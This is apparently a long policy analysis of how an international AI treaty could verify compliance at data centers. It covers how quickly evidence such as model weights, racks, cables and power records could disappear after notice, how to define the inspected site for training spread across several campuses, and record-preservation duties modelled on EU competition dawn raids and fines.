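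Some logs are just as short-lived. Salpekar and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool that collects traces from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds but keeps them only temporarily in the servers' memory. Other evidence ends up in systems that have little to do with training. The researchers on the 504-chip cluster used spikes in storage traffic to work out when each failed run had last saved a checkpoint. Deleting a checkpoint doesn't remove that spike from the storage logs, but the operator controls those logs too, so inspectors can't rely on them unless a rule protects them.

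The weights differ from the other evidence because a violator wants to keep them. They may survive for years, though probably not at the site that inspectors visit. The time needed to send them elsewhere depends on their size and the speed of the connection:

transfer time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

If the model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, its weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 100 gigabits per second would transfer them in 160 seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which the general-purpose network alone provides twice that speed, 200 gigabits per second, for each chip. The table shows how many copies of the weights could leave the data center during different notice periods.

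| Warning | Complete copies that could leave |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 |
| 2 hours | 45 |
| 12 hours | 270 |
| 24 hours | 540 |
| 5 days | 2,700 |

To resume training, the operator would need a full checkpoint, which is larger than the weights. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the full checkpoint is 923 gigabytes and the weights alone are about 225. At the same ratio, a full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model would be about 8 terabytes and take 11 minutes to send, so the operator could send about 66 copies in 12 hours.

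Real transfers are often much slower than the connection allows. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports network storage that wrote only about 50 megabytes per second, so writing a 152-gigabyte model took around 50 minutes. At that speed, the 2 terabytes would take 11 hours. Twelve hours' notice would then leave time to move one copy instead of 270, but the operator needs only one. With the faster connection, the notice period would have to be less than three minutes to prevent the first copy from getting out.

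### Cables, chips and buildings

Physical evidence lasts much longer, particularly at a large site. Meta's cluster, for example, has about 83,000 chips in five buildings and draws 150 megawatts. Each rack holds 36 chips, so there are about 2,300 racks, each with two cooling racks beside it.

As a rough assumption, suppose a loaded rack weighs just over a tonne, a truck can carry ten racks, and the operator can disconnect and load 100 racks a day. Emptying the site would then take 23 days and about 230 truckloads, even if the operator left all the cooling racks behind. The next table shows how fast the operator would have to work to finish within some of the access times in existing agreements.

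| Time available | Racks per hour | One rack every |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 192 | 19 seconds |
| 5 days | 19 | 3 minutes |
| 24 days | 4 | 15 minutes |

Twelve hours would be too short to truck the hardware out. Removing it in five days would take about 46 truckloads a day, which would be hard to miss at the gates or in satellite images. The 24 days in the Iran deal would be enough.

A smaller cluster could be removed much faster. Five thousand chips would fill about 140 racks, which the same crew could remove in a day and a half with 14 truckloads. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers of about this size could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors can't assume every suspicious site will be as big as Meta's.

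The network cables would be quicker to remove than the racks. Meta connects each chip to the training network through two 400-gigabit links, which makes about 166,000 links. If unplugging one took ten seconds, 50 people could unplug them all in a little over nine hours. The cables are useful evidence because they show which chips could have worked together. At the largest scale, they run between buildings. Salpekar and colleagues describe a network that joins several nearby data centers into one cluster.

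Cabling is probably the closest thing in a data center to the pipework of an enrichment plant. An operator who pulled out the cables for an inspection would have to plug each one back into the right port before training could resume, which would disrupt its work much more than pausing a job would. But cables show only what a cluster could do, not which jobs it ran.

Buildings and power lines are the longest-lasting evidence. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the size of AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts. Demolishing one would take months and attract attention, and it would not remove the site from older satellite images. Landsat satellites, for example, have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972.

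### How the grid recorded two sudden drops in Virginia

Grid operators record large changes in power use, whatever happens inside the data centers. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. During those faults, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid. About 1,260 megawatts of that disconnected at the third fault, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours.

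These figures come from the January 2025 *Incident Review* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Six months after the faults, NERC could still give the start of each one to the millisecond.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. Total load on the grid run by PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in 65 seconds (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The data centers reconnected within 30 minutes. PJM describes this as the largest such event it has experienced.

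If a suspected data center's load had dropped shortly after the first warning, inspectors could use records like these to find exactly when it dropped. They would need readings for the individual site, since PJM's total covers the whole region. Such readings are possible. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a NERC measurement in which the load of a 50-megawatt block at an AI training site changed by roughly half in a quarter of a second.

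But a drop in load doesn't prove that a job stopped. In Virginia, the data centers' own controls switched them to batteries and generators to protect the equipment, so the computers could keep running. NERC found that some of these controls count disturbances and typically disconnect the site from the grid after three within a minute. A training cluster's load also dips during normal operation, including whenever the chips wait for a checkpoint.

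A job can also stop without a noticeable drop in power use if a lawful job quickly replaces it. Some sites may install batteries like those that Jensen and colleagues propose, which spread a sudden drop over tens of seconds to protect the grid. The timing of a drop is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but weak evidence by itself.

### What remains after the job stops

Stopping a job ends the violation, but it does not erase the weeks of work that came before. Beam's run, for example, used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Meta's site draws about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Beam's run would have drawn about 11 megawatts and used about 5.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

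An hourly meter would have recorded about 526 readings. If the operator had stopped the run 12 hours early because of an inspection, only the last 12 readings would have changed. The other 514 would still show a large cluster running under heavy load for three weeks.

Each of Beam's 103 recoveries probably caused a short dip in power use, usually about ten minutes long. Hourly readings would blur these dips, but readings taken every minute could show them. Inspectors could then compare the dips with the operator's account of what the cluster was doing. Large companies keep some data of this kind. For example, Ardestani and colleagues chart the peak minute of cooling power at one switchboard for every day over ten months.

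None of this identifies the model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false positive rate. The readings are more useful if the operator has to account for them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could keep a register of what its chips have done and show that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. An operator who had hidden a three-week run would have to explain what else used 5.8 gigawatt-hours.

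If the operator rents its chips, the cloud company has records too. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a small Tamil language model on a rented eight-chip machine. The final checkpoint reached another computer at 07:48, and by 07:51 the rented machine had disappeared from the provider's list. The invoices remained, and they totaled $4,776.50. Since the machine cost $31.92 an hour, anyone who saw the invoices could work out that the customer had paid for about 150 hours.

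Bigger customers leave more detailed records. According to Ansari, the data that cloud companies already collect for billing and other purposes include chip types, hours used, network layout, power draw and network traffic. These records don't exist for an operator that owns its chips, but its purchase history does. Ardestani and colleagues explain that, 6 to 12 months before a new chip is generally available, Meta has to plan its power supply and decide how many chips to buy. The chip seller's records may therefore begin a year or more before the training run.

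Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. Sales records also stay useful for a long time, since a buyer should still be able to account for a chip bought three years ago.

Whether such records survive depends on who holds them. A private company can't delete its utility's meter readings, but a government behind the violation may be able to. China's main grid companies are state-owned, and a Chinese data center with Huawei chips also has a domestic supplier. If a government is the suspected violator, the safest records are those held abroad, such as satellite images and foreign suppliers' sales records.

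The people who worked on the run may also remember it for decades. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes interviews and whistleblower programs among its six layers of verification, and notes that they are relatively simple and have precedents. But it is uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people are. Staff may also not know that a job was forbidden, especially if it looked like any other training run.

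## Drawing a perimeter around networked computing

A fence around a data center may enclose only part of a training run, unlike a fence around a chemical plant, which encloses the reactor that inspectors want to see. Companies have already run training jobs across sites about 1,000 kilometers apart. An AI treaty would therefore have to define what is inspected partly by its network connections, and inspectors would have to watch those connections and enter linked sites at nearly the same time.

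### Runs that don't fit inside a fence

A campus of several buildings is the simplest case. If the buildings stand close together, one line can go around all of them.

It is harder to draw a perimeter around computing spread across separate sites. In October 2026, WhiteFiber began selling computing on two data centers 83 kilometers apart that work as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The buildings are QTS data centers and Zayo provides the fiber, so inspectors might need all three companies to cooperate in order to examine the cluster.

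Operators can also rent some of the chips they need. *GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, mentions companies that rent outside chips because they have too few of their own. A perimeter around such a company's own building would leave out the rented chips.

A run can span several countries. *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026), from the open-source software foundation CNCF, describes a test system with AI chips in Quebec and Atlanta, controlled from Frankfurt. The Frankfurt machines had only ordinary processors, so inspectors looking for AI chips there would have found none.

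An operator who receives notice in one country can also move a job to another country, sending a checkpoint within minutes and resuming there the same day.

### Tightly linked sites

According to *Agora* (2026), conventional training assumes that the links between chips carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few millionths of a second. Light in a fiber takes about five thousandths of a second to travel 500 kilometers and back, roughly a thousand times longer, so operators keep the most frequent exchanges within each site. In data parallelism, a common way to divide the work, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their updates after every step.

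With good links and software, training split between data centers works well over long distances. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, and the run reached over 96 percent of single-site speed. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across connected data centers, according to *FoMoE* (2026).

Microsoft has linked large campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes a network of sites supporting one job. The company laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in a year, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). WhiteFiber's much shorter link carries 136,000 gigabits per second with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to WEKA's *Scaling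 AI Across Sites* (2026).

*Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) finds that network bottlenecks between regions can still make training take up to 24 times as long. The simulations in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) suggest that even when links are fast, delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can leave chips idle for a significant share of the time. NVIDIA avoided most of this idle time by sending data while the chips were still computing.

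Inspectors can tell relatively easily which sites train together in this way, because the sites need a fast private link that somebody had to build.

### Low-communication training over ordinary networks

Other methods send much less data between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides the chips into groups that train separately, without having to wait for one another. It splits the model into 24 pieces, and at each step the groups send one piece to a coordinating program, which merges their versions and sends the result back.

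*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight such groups in different parts of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one data center, while the conventional method was 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls the comparison with the conventional method somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for that run. The sites used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide.

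The table shows how fast the link between two sites would have to be for them to spend 90 percent of their time computing. The middle column comes from the paper's simulations, with steps of five seconds. The last column multiplies those figures by 200, on the rough assumption that the required speed grows in proportion to the size of the model.

| Method | 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
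|---|---|---|
| Conventional data parallelism | 21 Gbit/s | 4,200 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 0.34 Gbit/s | 68 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with compressed updates | 0.08 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s |

A trillion-parameter run over ordinary connections therefore looks possible, though a 12-billion-parameter test is weak evidence for a model more than 80 times larger.

Some projects even train over the public internet on volunteers' machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work at the scale of the largest models, but argues that these projects are unlikely to gather enough chips for that this decade. A government violating a treaty would find this easier, because it could use data centers it already controls.

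### Five ways to define the inspected object

Two closely related treaty drafts define what they regulate by the number of chips. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
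- they are networked to perform workloads together.

According to the notes, 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so the rule should not affect ordinary people. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's staff could change the size limit immediately and keep the change in place for up to 30 days without the council's approval. That would be useful if training methods improved suddenly.

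*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the same 16-chip limit for clusters outside monitored facilities. It also requires approval and monitoring for any run of more than 10^22 operations and forbids runs of more than 10^24.

At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10^24 operations. A hundred separate sets of 16 could do it together in about 18 days, ignoring losses from communication. Each set would be within the limit on its own. The draft treaty's third condition would make them one cluster, but only if inspectors knew they were working together.

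The table compares these definitions with the alternatives.

| Object defined by | What it misses | What it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Linked campuses and rented chips elsewhere | Other companies' machines inside the fence |
| Operator | Rented chips and runs with several owners | Every unrelated site the company runs |
| Connected chips above a threshold | Coordinating computers without AI chips | Lawful clusters, and separate tenants in one building |
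| Network boundary | Drives that people carry out, and secret cables | Lawful jobs behind the same links |
| Job | Jobs that the operator disguises | Very little |

The same-place condition is broader than it looks. The draft gives three eight-chip servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, and the definition doesn't require them to have the same owner. Three small firms each renting one server in the same building could therefore form a covered cluster, even if the servers aren't connected to each other.

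A definition based on AI chips can also leave out the machine that coordinates the run. In Google's system, the coordinating program runs on ordinary processors and holds the current version of the whole model. It also records which groups took part at each step and how much data they processed. Inspectors who found that record could list the groups in the run and trace them to their sites, but the operator could delete the record.

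Defining the object of inspection as the alleged computing job matches the suspicion best, but inspectors can't see a job from outside. A treaty would probably need different definitions for different purposes. It could use the number of chips to decide which sites states must register, and network connections to decide which of those sites inspectors may enter in a single inspection. The alleged job would then limit what inspectors could ask about once inside.

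### Watching network links as exits

Inspectors watch the gates at a chemical site, but at a data center they would also need a list of the cables that leave it. Fibers are easy to count where they enter a building (WhiteFiber's link has only 12 strands), but an undeclared buried cable is hard to find from outside the fence.

Once inspectors have the list, they could record how much data crosses each link, when, and where it goes. A conventional training run would stand out because it sends a large amount of data at every step. Low-communication training would be much easier to hide. The 16 gigabits per second in the earlier table would take up about 0.01 percent of a link like WhiteFiber's. Google's method also splits the model into roughly equal pieces to avoid traffic peaks, so inspectors might not see any bursts.

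Inspectors can still use traffic volume to decide which sites to ask about. At 16 gigabits per second, two campuses would exchange about 170 terabytes a day. Routine backups could also be that large, so the operator might have an innocent explanation.

To test that explanation, inspectors would need to know something about the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept data passing between chips and check it against what the operator has declared. The devices could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware, and many of the technologies in the report don't exist yet.

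Limiting the speed of the links might be simpler than inspecting the traffic on them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections would be fast enough to deliver a finished model's answers, but too slow for training. If each chip produces 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, the whole group needs about 20 megabits per second. Google's method needed about 80 for the 5-billion-parameter model, so a limit could be set between the two, but the margin is small. Better compression or less frequent exchanges could reduce the bandwidth that training needs and eliminate that margin.

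### Two campuses, 500 kilometers apart

Suppose a company runs campus A in country A and campus B in country B, 500 kilometers away, linked by private fiber. Both countries belong to the treaty. A third country suspects that the company is using both campuses for a forbidden training run.

Under the chemical treaty's perimeter rules, a site with several parts needs one continuous line around all of them. A line enclosing a corridor only half a kilometer wide would still be about 1,000 kilometers long and cross a border twice. Realistically, the accuser would have to make two requests, one to each country, each with its own perimeter.

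Each host could then negotiate its own perimeter and use its own time limits. If campus A were registered and campus B were not, inspectors could enter A 39 hours after the notice but might have to wait 120 hours at B. For the 81 hours in between, the company could delete files at B or continue the run there. The inspectors would watch the vehicle gates at both campuses but have no right to record the data crossing the fiber.

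A network-based rule would treat both campuses and the fiber as one object, so the accuser would make a single request. The rule could also cover any other registered site that had exchanged more than a set amount of data with either campus in the past month. The table shows how the inspection would differ.

| | Chemical rules | Network-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One for each country | One for the linked campuses |
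| Who receives notice | Each government, for its own campus | Both governments at the same moment, then the company and the fiber's owner |
| Exits that inspectors watch | Vehicle gates | Vehicle gates and all outside network links |
| The private fiber | Nobody records it | Inspectors record it as a link inside the object |
| Entry | Up to 81 hours apart in this case | At the same time |

Recording the private fiber would not be enough, because a low-communication run might continue over the campuses' ordinary internet connections if inspectors disconnected the fiber. The fiber's owner would also have to show inspectors the equipment along the route, because the company could have connected a third site at one of the huts where the signal is amplified. A signal usually needs amplifying every 80 to 100 kilometers, so there would probably be about five huts between the campuses.

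Inspectors should enter both campuses at once because each has a full copy of the model. If they entered only campus A, the company could delete everything there and keep the copy at B. In a conventional run, losing one campus stops the job until the operator restarts it on the other. Under Google's method, the remaining groups continue without a pause, and a group that returns copies the current model from one of them. Campus A could therefore rejoin the run after the inspectors left, and the company would lose only the computing time A missed.

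Inspectors would have to enter the connected sites within minutes of each other to keep data from being moved. A full checkpoint can be sent over a fast link in 11 minutes, so even entries half an hour apart would leave time to move it. Two governments are unlikely to coordinate entry that precisely. Simultaneous entry would help more with evidence that takes hours to remove, such as cables and chips. For the data, inspectors would depend on recorders already running on the links.

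### Objections from tenants, governments and inspectorates

Cloud companies could object that recording a data center's links would expose customers who aren't under suspicion. A recorder could keep short digital fingerprints instead of the data, which would protect the content but still reveal who communicated with whom. The problem is smaller on links that carry only AI work. Microsoft built such a network between its AI sites and keeps general cloud traffic off it, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also limits its proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would leave out most customers. The objection is strongest for large clouds where many companies share chips and cables. A treaty would probably have to require separate links for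 very large jobs in those clouds.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem. Country A can't promise access to a campus in country B, and if B hasn't joined the treaty, inspectors have no right to enter. The treaty could require both governments to agree to joint inspections before a company connects large clusters across their border. If either refused, the company would have to keep the link too slow for training. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would go further and deny countries outside the treaty any chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. It would also let a majority of its 15-member council approve an inspection, so neither host country could block a joint request alone.

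The third objection is that there would never be enough inspectors. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, is technically feasible. Sending each site a team of 30, the team size in Tucker's fictional chemical case, would take 690 inspectors. Just watching two busy gates at each site around the clock would take 276.

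Recorders don't work in shifts, so they could reduce these numbers considerably. Every site in a run like this also works on the same model, so good records from one site could be enough to prove the violation. Inspectors could record the links at all 23 sites and enter only a few, chosen at random. Smaller sites would still be a problem, because a government determined to cheat could split a run among many of them, and an inspectorate would never have the resources to send a full team to each.

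## Duties to freeze activity and preserve records

Since inspectors can't enter every linked site at once, they depend on the accused to leave evidence alone until they arrive. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires little of a host here. In enforcing EU competition law, the European Commission requires much more of the companies it searches and can fine those that disobey, but its inspectors come without warning. An operator with hours of notice could delete the important files before a similar duty had any practical effect, so an AI treaty would need records that nobody can delete without leaving a visible gap.

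### What a host may change after the notice

Part X of the chemical treaty's Verification Annex imposes no general duty to freeze activity. After receiving notice, a host may keep the plant running, finish a batch and move equipment between buildings. It must eventually log departing vehicles, but Part X doesn't require it to preserve its records. The site's staff only have to tell inspectors which records are available.

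New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had stricter rules. The host had to restrict movements at a base within an hour of learning that inspectors had chosen it. The restrictions covered missiles and anything large enough to contain one, as well as work on the warheads. They suited missiles, which guards can recognize by their size, but they wouldn't stop anyone from copying or deleting a file.

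By contrast, paragraph 48 of Part X of the chemical treaty, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, expressly permits a host to hide or switch off several things that inspectors would need to see at a data center.

| Permitted measure | At a chemical plant | At a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Protects recipes and contracts | Could remove training plans and chip schedules |
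| Shrouding computers | Hides control screens, but not the reactor | Hides the suspected equipment |
| Logging off computers | Leaves chemical residue in place | Closes the job records |
| Turning off devices that display data | Hides temperatures and flow rates | Hides power and network readings |

In return, the host must show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, and it may not use its right to protect national security to conceal a violation.

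This exchange is reasonable at a chemical plant, where a brief look under a cover may show that a machine fills bottles. At a data center, a look inside a server rack would not show what the chips had been computing. To prove that the work was lawful, the host would have to open the job records, which are on the computers it has just logged off. If it refused, inspectors could report that it had not made a reasonable effort, but they still wouldn't have evidence of a forbidden training run.

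An AI treaty could let hosts cover screens while requiring them to keep the computers on and the records accessible. Inspectors would also need a way to search the records without learning everything in them, and competition inspectors already have procedures for this.

### How the European Commission secures files

The Commission searches companies that it suspects of fixing prices or otherwise restricting competition. Lawyers call these unannounced inspections "dawn raids". According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), inspectors may enter and choose the offices they want to use without waiting for the company's lawyers. They can then require staff to:

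- turn on litigation holds, which stop a computer system from deleting selected data;
- block individual user accounts;
- disconnect running computers from the network;
- remove drives and put them back;
- provide log files that show how staff carried out these instructions.

Inspectors block the email accounts of key people partly to stop those people from destroying messages and partly to read emails exchanged during the inspection, according to the European Commission's *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers*.

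As soon as a company receives the inspection decision, it must take all appropriate measures to preserve evidence and must tell its staff about this duty. The duty continues after the inspectors leave. Even negligent deletion can count as obstruction, for which the Commission may fine the company up to 1 percent of its previous year's turnover.

The company's secrets also get some protection, mainly through rules about copies. Inspectors can duplicate a drive, search the duplicate and return the original. The company can review the documents they select and object, for example, that one is confidential legal advice. If the search takes too long, inspectors can take a copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to watch them open it. They wipe their own storage media at the end.

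Similar rules could work for a data center's logs. A copy of the model weights would be much more sensitive, since anyone who stole it would have the model. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, that can run computations without revealing the underlying data. Inspectors could examine the sealed weights there, but someone would have to build the facility first.

### A broken seal and some deleted messages

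On the afternoon of 29 May 2006, four European Commission officials and six from Germany's competition authority began inspecting the energy company E.ON Energie in Munich. They couldn't finish that day, so they locked the documents they had selected in a room and stuck a plastic seal across the door and its frame. The company later said 20 other keys to the room were in circulation. The next morning the seal had moved about two millimeters, and the word "VOID" had appeared all over it, which happens when someone peels the seal off.

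These details come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012). E.ON submitted three expert reports on the effects of a cleaning product, aging and humidity on the seal. It also provided statements from 20 people with keys, who said they had not opened the door. E.ON noted that the documents in the room appeared unchanged.

The Commission fined E.ON €38 million in January 2008 over a broken seal, and the EU's courts upheld the fine. They held that the Commission had to prove that the seal was broken, but not that anybody had entered the room. A company can't discredit a seal merely by suggesting that it might have been defective, because the Commission would then be unable to use seals at all, according to the court's press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, *E.ON Energie AG v Commission*, 2012).

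The other case involved International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which the Commission inspected in France in March 2023. A senior employee learned that he was a target of the inspection and deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. Inspectors discovered the deletion when they examined his phone, and they recovered most, possibly all, of the relevant messages. IFF immediately admitted what had happened and helped with the recovery.

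According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), the Commission calculated the fine by starting from 0.3 percent of IFF's turnover and halving that because the company had cooperated. The resulting fine was 0.15 percent of €10.615 billion, or €15.9 million. Recovering the messages didn't cancel the offense, because IFF had still handed over incomplete records.

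The table compares these fines with two others listed in the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024).

| Company | Obstruction | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | Broken seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux | Broken seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors | Use of a blocked email account and diversion of incoming emails | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
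| IFF | Deleted messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

The Commission says such fines should be high enough that companies don't obstruct an inspection to avoid a larger fine for the underlying offense. The legal limits make this difficult, because the maximum is 1 percent of turnover for obstruction and 10 percent for a cartel. A company that expected a 5 percent cartel fine would pay less if it destroyed the only evidence, even if inspectors were certain to notice. In some cases, the Commission has instead increased the cartel fine because of the obstruction, but it then needs enough other evidence to prove the cartel.

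An AI treaty would have the same problem if the penalty for deleting records were smaller than the penalty for a forbidden training run.

### No one can fine a government

The Commission's rules work because courts uphold its fines and it has legal authority over companies. Treaty bodies have no comparable power over governments. After Russia blocked New START inspections in August 2022, the United States declared it noncompliant in January 2023. Russia responded the next month by suspending its participation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024).

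National laws could fill part of the gap. If a treaty required each government to impose preservation duties on its own data centers, the government could fine a company that deleted records without the government's knowledge. But a government that had ordered the deletion would be unlikely to punish the company for obeying.

In that case, the treaty has to specify the consequences of a missing record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. It could also presume that the refusal hides a more serious violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Other parties could then respond without first proving what the missing record contained.

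### Duties that begin before an accusation

The Commission already issues some preservation orders without an inspection. In March 2024 it told Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to keep documents that might show whether they were complying with the EU's rules for large digital platforms (European Commission (2024)). In January 2026 it ordered the social media company X to keep all internal documents and data about its AI chatbot, Grok, until the end of the year. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* reported that the Commission had not yet opened an investigation. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

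An AI treaty could require the operator of every registered data center to keep records from the day of registration. The records would show when each job started and ended, how many chips it used, who submitted it, and when it saved a checkpoint. The operator might have to keep them for two years, long enough to cover a training run and the time an accuser needs to become suspicious.

To stop the operator from quietly changing old records, the clause could require it to lodge a fingerprint of them with a third party every hour. Almost any change to a file changes its fingerprint, or hash. The operator would link the fingerprints into a chain:

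this hour's fingerprint = hash(this hour's records + last hour's fingerprint)

Changing a record from three weeks ago would change that hour's fingerprint and every later one, so they would no longer match the third party's copies. At 32 bytes each, a year of hourly fingerprints would take up about 280 kilobytes. They would reveal almost nothing about the records if the operator added random data before calculating each one, so that nobody could test guesses about the contents. The third party could be the treaty's inspectorate or an institution in a neutral country.

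The operator could deposit fingerprints of its checkpoints in the same way without giving anyone the weights. It would also have to keep some of the checkpoints, perhaps one a day, so that inspectors could compare them with the fingerprints.

A fingerprint shows that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true when it was made. An operator could describe a forbidden training run as a climate simulation from the start. Inspectors could test that description by checking whether the chips' declared work accounts for the site's power use, or by repeating a short part of the job on computers they trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses both methods but lists code and data designed to make the repeated run misleading as an unsolved problem.

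### A hold on deletion when notice arrives

Continuous records would probably contain only a summary of each job, so a second duty would require the operator to stop deleting the more detailed logs, checkpoints and training data once notice arrived. The operator would also have to turn off the automatic deletion of old checkpoints.

A rule against deleting anything would quickly become impractical. A full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 8 terabytes. If the job saves one every ten minutes, keeping them all would add 48 terabytes an hour, or almost 5,800 over the five days it can take to begin inspecting an undeclared chemical site. Keeping one checkpoint an hour would reduce this to 960 terabytes. The operator could delete the others after submitting their fingerprints.

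Data in the chips' working memory can't be preserved this way, because a running job constantly overwrites it. A treaty should therefore list the data the operator must keep instead of requiring the operator to preserve "all evidence".

The operator also has to know what to do with the suspected job. The treaty could require the operator either to halt the job or to let it run under observation.

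| | Halting the job | Observing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A final checkpoint and existing logs | Live activity, network traffic and new checkpoints |
| If the suspicion is right | Training stops | The forbidden model keeps improving |
| If the suspicion is wrong | The operator loses computing time | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| What inspectors need | Assurance that the job doesn't resume elsewhere | Recording devices already in place |

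Observing a running job is usually better for collecting evidence than halting it. A guilty operator wants to stop the job anyway, and a mandatory halt would give it a lawful reason to do so. Halting makes more sense if the forbidden model is nearly finished and could itself be dangerous.

An order to keep the job running would also have to allow for ordinary faults, which might interrupt a job on 100,000 chips every 18 minutes. The operator could restart the same job as long as it recorded the fault and submitted a fingerprint of the checkpoint it resumed from. Switching the chips to a different job would require the inspectors' consent.

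### Costs, false alarms and malicious requests

Preserving records costs less than halting work, but some companies already consider it too expensive. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) asked for views on a new power to order preservation separately from an inspection. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argued in *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025) that the costs would probably far outweigh the value of the evidence. Other respondents thought such orders would be less intrusive than dawn raids, according to McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids*. Mayer Brown's *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026) reports that companies can't easily preserve all their data and that a draft law is expected in the first half of 2027.

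A halt would cost much more. At about $4 per chip-hour, roughly what the developer of the Tamil model in the earlier example paid, idling 16,000 chips for five days would cost $7.7 million, and idling 100,000 would cost about $48 million. The operator should at least be able to keep serving customers, since hospitals and businesses might depend on models running in the same building. A halt should apply only to the suspected job unless the operator can't separate it from the rest.

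Delay may also matter more than money. If two countries are competing to develop AI, either could accuse the other just to interrupt a training run. With five requests a year and a five-day halt for each, the accused country would lose 25 days. A rule like the chemical treaty's, which requires a three-quarters vote to stop an abusive request, would be weak protection.

The treaty could therefore make the hold on deletion automatic, because it does little harm if the accusation is false, but require a vote to halt activity. The halt could expire after three days unless inspectors found something. An accuser whose request was baseless might also have to compensate the operator.

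Accidents, as well as accusations, would cause false alarms. Suppose 1,000 data centers each submit a fingerprint every hour, or 8.76 million a year. If a fault destroys the matching records in one case in 100,000, inspectors would find about 88 innocent gaps a year. Keeping a second copy in another building would nearly eliminate these gaps if the two copies failed independently, since both would be lost in only one case in ten billion. A software error that damaged both copies would still cause a false alarm.

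The E.ON judgment suggests how to handle such gaps. Once the third party had shown that a record was missing, the operator would need evidence of an accident, such as a failed drive, and could not simply say that drives sometimes fail.

### When deletion is itself evidence

A duty to preserve records from the time of the request makes deleting them a violation but can't prevent it. The IFF employee deleted his messages while the inspection was under way. An operator with 12 hours' notice would have much more time to delete records and would probably be better prepared.

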